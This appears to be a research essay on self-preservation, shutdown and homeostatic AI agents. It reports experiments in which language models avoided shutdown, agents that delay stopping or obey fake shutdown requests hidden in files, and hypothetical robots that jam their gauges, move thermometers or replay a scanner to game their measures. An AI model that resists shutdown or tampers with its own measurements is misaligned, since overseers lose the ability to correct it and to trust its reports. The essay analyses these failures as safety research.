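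Thorstad thinks the agent gives up too much. Suppose a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the agent can collect more coins in the longer game. A trained agent will still choose the short game about half the time, however many coins the long one offers. Thornley acknowledges a different problem, that the agent can be reckless. Suppose honest work earns $1 today and theft earns $2, and either way the agent will earn another $100 tomorrow if it is still running. Theft earns more whether the agent is shut down today or runs until tomorrow, so the agent steals, even if stealing makes shutdown today 99% likely and honest work makes it only 1% likely. With those odds, theft earns $3 on average, while honest work would have earned $100. Thornley replies that the owner can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

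An agent can also resist shutdown without giving anything up. A paperclip-making agent, for example, might build its factory over the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident. He also considers whether a POST agent could create helpers that don't satisfy POST. An exact copy would satisfy it, and he expects the agent to find it difficult to produce a capable helper that doesn't.

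POST is incompatible with a pure survival objective. A survival agent ranks lives only by their length, so removing its preferences about length would leave it with none. A set-point agent could satisfy POST by preferring smaller deviations among lives of the same length. It would also have a reason to keep its battery charged, because Thornley counts a life as over only when the agent receives a shutdown signal, and a robot with a flat battery would spend the rest of its life unable to act. A designer might therefore be able to build a robot that keeps itself charged but has no preference about when it is switched off.

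### Telling the two motives apart

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) proposes a test, the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol, for whether an existing agent wants to survive for its own sake. The test distinguishes agents that maximise the discounted number of steps they stay alive from agents that maximise a task reward and survive only because doing so helps them earn it.

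Altman built both kinds of agent and put them in a grid of 100 squares containing a goal and a trap that shut them down. At each of 100 steps, Altman recorded seven numbers, including the agent's position, action and reward, and whether it was alive. A statistical model, which uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary computer, compressed the record into eight hidden units. Altman divided the units in half and computed the entropy of one half. Altman expected this entropy to be higher for agents that value survival itself, because their records should link the two halves more closely.

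The average entropies differed by 0.381, and the full test, which adds several other measures, correctly classified every agent of the main types. When Altman mixed the two objectives in eleven proportions, entropy mostly rose with the weight on survival (correlation 0.934).

The test did much worse outside these conditions. It misclassified between 40% and 75% of agents designed to mimic survival-seekers, and 40% of agents that behaved very erratically. The difference in entropy shrank from 0.863 on the original grid to 0.0025 on a grid of 2,500 squares, and was slightly negative when Altman applied the trained model to agents in a corridor. Altman used 30 runs of each kind of agent, although the protocol requires at least 100 for practical use. He describes the protocol as a first step that isn't ready for such use.

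The reasoning also has two problems. First, Altman introduces the protocol because the two kinds of agent can behave identically, but its only input is a record of what an agent did and what happened to it, so two agents with identical records would get identical scores. Second, each term in Altman's formula for the model's energy involves only one hidden unit, so the units are independent of one another once the input is fixed. The entropy of one half therefore measures how uncertain its own units are and can't measure any dependence between the halves.

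A more direct test is to give the agent a choice in which the two motives conflict, such as the offer of a better delivery robot. The tester then wouldn't have to infer the motive from behaviour that either one could explain, although an agent that suspected a test could still hide its preference.

### How current models respond to shutdown

Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied when told exactly how to let the shutdown happen. The models also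 complied when told that the purpose was to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system, whereas an agent with a survival objective would refuse.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger test. The researchers inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming work and collected 63,000 responses from seven recent models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. They failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in another and 1.4% in recordings of real developers at work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the second set of tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any set.

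Without the signature check, the rate on the second set rose to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5. But models that stop readily are also easy for an impostor to stop. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

When the models gave a reason for carrying on, it was most often that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first or that the work was nearly finished. Kimi K3 confirmed that one request was genuine but still asked to postpone because it had completed a fix and hadn't submitted it. One would expect these reasons from an agent that treats its continued operation as a means to an end, although a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Biyani and colleagues also point out that they measured only how models respond once a request arrives, so a model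 that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

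## Whether the specification problem and goal misgeneralisation go away

A designer who gives the charging robot a set point doesn't have to score chargers, corridors or routes. But the designer still has to choose the variables the robot regulates, their targets and weights, the sensors that measure them, the system the robot has to keep going and how far ahead it looks, and any of these choices can be wrong.

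### What the designer still chooses

Suppose, as before, that each step of charging adds 10 units and heats the robot's motors by 2 degrees. The target charge is 70 with a weight of 1, and the target temperature is 40 degrees with a weight of 4. The robot keeps charging as long as the next step lowers the weighted sum of its squared deviations. If it starts with a charge of 50 and its motors at 40 degrees, it charges to 70 and stops. Here is one mistake of each kind:

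| Choice | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The designer leaves out motor temperature | With its motors already at 70 degrees, the robot charges from 10 to 70, heats them to 82 and burns them out |
| Targets | The target temperature is 20 degrees instead of 40 | It refuses to charge beyond 50 |
| Weights | The thermometer reports in Fahrenheit, but the weight is still 4 | It stops charging at 60 |
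| Sensors | The battery gauge reads 10 units too high | At cell 10 it turns back with 11 units instead of 21, and runs flat at cell 5 |
| Boundary | The designer tells it to keep its control program running and doesn't mention its body | It copies the program to an office computer and lets the body run flat |
| Horizon | It looks only ten steps ahead | At cell 20 with 35 units it finds no danger, though it needs 41 to get back |

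The mistaken temperature target leaves the battery undercharged even though the charge target is right. Motors at 40 degrees are already 20 degrees from the wrong target, so two more degrees add 336 to the penalty, while ten more units of charge remove only 300. The Fahrenheit mistake works similarly, making every temperature deviation 1.8 times as large and its squared penalty 3.24 times as large.

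An engineer can settle several of these choices by reading the battery's data sheet or running the motors on a bench until they fail. This is an advantage over having to score every outcome the robot might cause. But the data sheet covers only the machine, not parcels or fire exits.

Candia-Rivera describes two further choices. The designer can penalise high and low readings differently, which makes sense for motors that burn out when hot but only run stiffly when cold. The designer can also let the robot's condition change how randomly it acts. Suppose the robot values going to its usual charger at 2 and searching for a new one at 1. With a randomness setting of 1, it goes to the usual charger 73% of the time. Lowering the setting to 0.25 when charge is short raises that to 98%, while raising the setting to 4 reduces it to 56%. Becoming more cautious helps if the usual charger works, but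 if someone has removed it, the robot will keep going back to where it used to be. Candia-Rivera cites support from biology for both lower and higher randomness, so copying animals doesn't tell the designer which to choose.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to any measure that becomes unreliable when someone uses it as a target.

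Suppose the robot delivers m parcels an hour, and the benefit to its owner, after breakages, is

benefit = m − m²/40

Suppose a delivery robot breaks more parcels the faster it works, so that the net benefit peaks at 10 when it delivers 20 parcels an hour. A robot that maximises deliveries and can reach 60 an hour breaks so many that the benefit is −30, while a robot with a target of 20 stops at the best rate. If the designer misjudges the target and enters 25, the benefit only drops to 9.4. Bounded targets therefore reduce the harm from pursuing a goal past the point where more is better, which is the main failure that Pihlakas and Kuriakose had in mind in *BioBlue*. The designer still has to know roughly where the good range lies, since a target of 50 would give a benefit of −12.5.

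Suppose the robot also has to keep a cold store at 5 degrees. Running the cooler uses 10 units of charge, and carrying the thermometer to a box of ice uses 2. Either way the thermometer reads 5 and the deviation is 0, so the robot saves charge by moving the thermometer. It does this without pushing any value to an extreme. The target may even make the tampering harder to notice. A machine that maximised the reading would push it to the end of the scale, where somebody would probably question it, but a steady reading of 5 degrees suggests that the cold store is working. The robot could also leave the thermometer in place and cool only the corner where it hangs.

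### Whether reality corrects the agent

Defenders of homeostatic agents can argue that an agent harms itself by faking its own readings, but defenders of an ordinary score can't. If the robot forces its battery gauge to read 70, its battery still runs down and the robot eventually stops working.

That is true, but the punishment may come too late to affect what the robot does. Suppose it is at cell 10 with 40 units, and its penalty at each step is the squared distance between the gauge reading and 70. It can walk home and charge, or spend one step jamming the gauge at 70 and then wait. If it jams the gauge, it runs flat after 40 steps, and the designer then penalises it by 4,900 a step for ever. The discounted penalties are:

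| Discount factor | Walk home and charge | Jam the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11,200 | 800 |
| 0.99 | 19,000 | 331,000 |

At 0.9, the robot jams the gauge even if it correctly predicts that it will run flat. A robot that counts the steps it actually runs has no reason to do this, because jamming the gauge doesn't extend its life. So the reply works for a survival objective, but it works for a set-point agent only if the agent is patient or its objective refers to the charge itself. Selection also helps in a population of robots, because those that jammed their gauges would be lost, but it can't help when there is only one robot.

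Animals' internal signals can also mislead them. People feel the urge to breathe mainly because carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. A swimmer who breathes hard before a dive clears out carbon dioxide, so they feel comfortable underwater and can faint from lack of oxygen.

The reply fails altogether for the cold store. If the robot moves the thermometer, the food spoils and the robot's battery is no worse off. Evolution made hunger roughly track the body's energy because animals whose hunger didn't track it died. No similar process connects the robot's survival to the state of somebody else's food.

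Christov-Moore and colleagues expect mortal agents to avoid drastic, irreversible actions because such actions can close off the agent's own future options, and they call this a possible guardrail. But they define the worst kind of irreversibility, entry into a terminal state, relative to the agent. If the warehouse robot shredded the only photograph of someone's grandmother, the loss would be irreversible, but the robot would have as many future options as before.

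### Coins, walls and keys

Even if a designer makes every choice correctly, the agent could end up pursuing something other than the intended goal. The coin experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, is an example. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of the video game CoinRun. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When it could later be anywhere in the level, the agent generally ignored it.

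Success rates alone can hide goal misgeneralisation. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and it got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that moved right while jumping and dropping at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, which could account for the difference, so its success rate doesn't show that it was pursuing the coin.

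Either "go right" or "go to the wall" would explain what the agent did in training. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those estimates. The part that chose actions and the part that estimated reward had learned different goals, both wrong, even though the reward was correct.

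A third experiment is more relevant to agents that need resources. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good habit, and the agent learned to seek keys for their own sake. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

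Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralisation requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire real skill, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not later. Both conditions are easy to meet. The agent is likely to learn the proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy is easier to recognise or appears more often. They distinguish this failure from misspecification by how well the agent scores on the reward it was given. An agent with a flawed reward scores well while doing the wrong thing, whereas the coin agent scored badly on a correct reward.

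More varied training helps, though the amount needed differs from task to task. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in new ones. Shah and colleagues found that an agent learned to go for the coin anywhere when training placed coins across the rightmost fifth of the level. In a maze where the goal was cheese in the top right corner, however, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until training varied the cheese's position over a fairly large area.

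### Earlier goals that persist

In the latest work, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict which goal an agent will acquire. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes. Twelve agents trained on one goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 had a second stage of training with a different goal. They then tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that the agent had never seen.

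Nothing in training told the agents how to choose between the objects, but their choices were largely consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would usually reach first in about 90% of the pairs left out when fitting the scores. Shape mostly influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer therefore can't assume that agents will always learn to pursue the same kind of feature.

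Goals from the first stage also persisted through the second. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which each feature has a value, and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to some total. Suppose the total is 4 and the agent learns about shape more readily than colour, so that training on a red cross gives "cross" 3.2 and "red" 0.8. The experimenter then trains it on a black cross. That object already has a value of 3.2, so training adds only 0.8, of which "black" gets 0.16. If the agent had started with black crosses, "black" would have got 0.8. If it has to choose between a red ring and a black ring, the model predicts it will go to the red one about 65% of the time, although its most recent training rewarded only black objects.

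The model fitted to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order matters less than the example might suggest. The experiments used one kind of network and one training method, with one random start per agent. If the result carries over, a designer who first trained a robot to look after itself and then trained it to deliver parcels couldn't count on the second stage to replace the preferences from the first.

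### An appetite for sweetness

Goal misgeneralisation could also happen in a homeostatic agent. Suppose a designer trains a simulated forager whose reward is the fall in its energy deficit. In training, every sweet food gives it energy and nothing else does. Pursuing sweetness and pursuing energy then earn the same reward, but sweetness is easier to detect before eating. The designer then moves the forager to a place with saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories, and unsweetened nuts, which have plenty. If the forager learned to pursue sweetness, it will search skilfully for saccharin and starve.

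The forager's ability to observe its own energy level may make matters worse, though it seems to be an advantage over the coin agent. A meal of saccharin leaves the forager hungry, and if it has learned to look for sweet food when its energy is low, it will look for more saccharin.

The agent may recover if it keeps learning and learns fast enough. Suppose it expects 10 units of energy from sweet food and 2 from nuts, and after each meal of saccharin it moves its estimate for sweet food a tenth of the way towards zero. The estimate drops below 2 after 16 meals. If the agent starts with 70 units of energy and uses 5 on each search for food, it runs out of energy after 14 meals, before it would have switched to nuts. If it moves its estimate a fifth of the way each time, it switches after 8 meals with 30 units left.

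This is a specification error if the designer calculates the forager's reward from taste, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, because saccharin then earns a high reward. If the reward follows the real energy deficit, the specification is right and the error is misgeneralisation in what the forager learned.

An agent trained on a bounded reward can also learn an unbounded goal. Suppose the charging robot has a set point of 70, but power is so scarce in training that its charge never rises above 50. Every unit it finds brings it closer to 70, so it could learn the rule "more charge is better" without losing any reward. In a building full of chargers, it might then fill its battery to 100, or start collecting batteries, like the agent that collected useless keys. To prevent this, the designer has to let the robot's charge rise above 70 during training.

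Human appetite shows parts of this pattern. Langosco and colleagues use people as an example of an earlier step in the same chain, because evolution selected for descendants and produced creatures that care about food and love. Sweetness is a proxy for energy, which is itself a proxy for leaving descendants. People who choose diet drinks know that the drinks contain almost no energy, and often choose them for that reason, so the desire for sweetness isn't simply a mistake about nutrition. They don't starve, because they still get hungry, have other cues and learn from what they eat. Cheap sugar causes a different problem, because it does contain the energy that sweetness suggests, and many people eat more of it than is good for them.

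Christov-Moore and colleagues expect mortal agents to learn what causes what. A forager that had done so would know that saccharin contains no energy, but it would stop eating saccharin only if it wanted energy rather than sweetness. Better knowledge corrects the forager's beliefs but can leave its tastes unchanged, just as people still enjoy diet drinks when they know the drinks contain little or no energy.

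### Moving homeostatic agents somewhere new

Some experiments do change a self-regulating agent's conditions. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues trained agents with four internal variables, each with a set point of 5, to find four resources on a grid. Some agents used a single network for all four needs, and others used a separate learner for each. Halfway through, the experimenters fixed one variable at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The single network's control of the other three variables deteriorated and didn't clearly recover, while the separate learners controlled them almost as well as before.

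Dulberg and colleagues present this as a sign that separate learners cope better with unfamiliar conditions. The formula for the drive may explain part of the difference. The single network's drive used n = 4 and m = 2, and with these settings thirst makes a meal less rewarding. Reducing one deviation from 2 to 1 normally gives a reward of 3, but if another variable is stuck 15 units too high, the reward is only about 0.03. The stuck variable therefore removed almost all the reward for correcting the others. The separate learners avoided this problem because each one's reward depended only on its own variable.

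*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) describes a network that adjusted its own learning rate while classifying images of handwritten digits. At intervals it could accept or reject a digit. Accepting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate, and accepting one from 5 to 9 raised it. The network tried both options on recent images and chose the one that gave better accuracy. The experimenters kept swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so a 0 might be labelled "nine".

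With no swaps, a network with a constant learning rate did slightly better. With a swap every 100 images, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-adjusting network kept improving. Man and colleagues attribute this to the self-adjusting network's vulnerability to its own mistakes. In their published pseudocode, though, the learning rate changes according to the digit the network outputs, so a wrong answer changes the rate exactly as it would if it were right. The experimenters' labels correct the network, and if those labels were wrong, the network would quickly learn the wrong ones. Man and colleagues also didn't compare the network with standard methods for adjusting a learning rate.

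Man and colleagues cite older robots that learned to approach a light and recovered after experimenters inverted their vision. In *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots*, a simulated robot adapts to a changed environment until it regains a homeostatic condition. *Active inference* (2019) tested agents by swapping the positions of a goal and a hazard. The active inference agent adapted naturally, while the ordinary reinforcement learning agents did worse for about 40 rounds, though according to the paper a better-designed learner might have kept up.

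These experiments show how well agents relearn when conditions change. None of them tests what an agent pursues when a cue like sweetness signalled energy during training but no longer does so after its learning has been switched off. That experiment would be easy to run on a grid. It would need three groups of agents: one trained with the link between cue and energy always intact, one with it broken in 2% of meals, and one with it broken in 20%. It would also need a baseline agent that eats whatever is nearest, for the same reason that the coin experiment needed one.

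### Why the robot would do anyone's work

Even if training succeeds, a robot whose only objective is to keep running has no reason to deliver parcels unless its owner specifies a separate score for delivering them.

Alternatively, the owner can give the robot electricity only in return for deliveries. A delivery to cell 10 and back takes 20 steps and uses 40 units. If the owner gives it 60 units per delivery, the robot gains 20 and can idle for 20 steps, so it needs to work only half the time. If the owner gives it 45, it can idle for only 5 steps after each delivery and has to work 80% of the time. Below 40, working shortens its life and it stops. An owner who wants more work from a robot with bounded needs therefore has a reason to keep its reserve low. But an agent is also most likely to gamble when its budget is nearly empty, as in the survival bandit. A robot that wants a larger reserve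 will work more, but it will also have more reason to look for other sources of electricity, and the arrangement ends if it finds an unlocked socket.

Giving the robot charge in return for deliveries also requires a way to measure deliveries. Suppose the owner's computer releases 60 units of charge whenever the scanner at a customer's door registers a parcel. The robot could take the scanner back to its charger and scan one parcel all day. Its survival now depends on the scanner's readings, so Goodhart's law applies to them. Deceiving the scanner no longer endangers the robot, because its battery really does charge.

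Approval has the same weakness. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that training language-model agents on feedback may reward the "appearance of correctness" instead of finished work. It adds that in a long task, even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions before anyone notices. An agent that needed good ratings to pay for its computing would have a further reason to look correct. One remedy is to check each step as well as the result. The survey finds that the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can verify each step, and doesn't show that such checks would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective across a long task. A camera in the corridor would catch the robot with the stolen scanner, but it might not catch a robot that delivered every parcel correctly while choosing its customers by the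 ratings they gave.

People work for pay too, and most employers get useful work from them despite measuring it imperfectly. Employers rely on inspections, contracts and reputations, and on employees who care about the work or would be ashamed to cheat. The robot's only reasons to do the job properly are inspections, contracts and reputation. Payment could still be enough for simple jobs that are easy to check, as long as the owner controls every source of power.

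### Human welfare as a regulated variable

A designer could put people's needs into the robot's drive, so that it needs no reward for helping them. Yoshida and Man's agents, for example, counted a partner's hunger as partly their own. The robot would then look after people for the same reason it charges its battery. This is already practical for narrow needs. Automated insulin pumps measure a patient's blood sugar and adjust the dose to keep it within range. However, the sensor can read falsely low when a patient sleeps on it, and the pump may then deliver too little insulin.

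Welfare as a whole is much harder to regulate. Suppose a care robot asks residents to rate their mood from 0 to 10 and has a set point of 7. If a resident reports a 9 after a visit from her daughter, the robot could correct the deviation by cutting the next visit short. The designer can remove the penalty for high ratings, as Candia-Rivera's formula allows. But the robot could still raise low ratings with a sedative, or by asking only after lunch. Adding sleep, pain and company as separate variables would make these tricks harder, but the designer would have to set a target and a weight for each.

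The designer also has to decide whose deficits count. Suppose three residents have deficits of 0, 1 and 5, and the robot minimises the sum of their squares, which is 26. If the third resident moves out, the sum drops to 1. The robot can therefore lower the sum more by persuading the neediest resident to leave than by reducing that resident's deficit to 2, which would bring the sum to 5. To prevent this, the designer has to keep counting people after they leave, just as the designer of the charging robot had to keep counting its deviation after its battery ran flat. The designer must also decide how to weight residents whose needs conflict. If two residents share a room and want it at 18 and 24 degrees, a robot that weights them equally will hold it at 21, which suits neither.

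The robot could ask people what they want and learn the targets from their answers, as in Russell's proposal for agents that start out uncertain about human preferences. Its objective of staying charged would not help it understand the answers. It would also have to treat the targets as guesses. If it defended its first estimate of a resident's ideal room temperature as firmly as it defends its own charge, it would turn the heating back up whenever she opened a window to cool the room.
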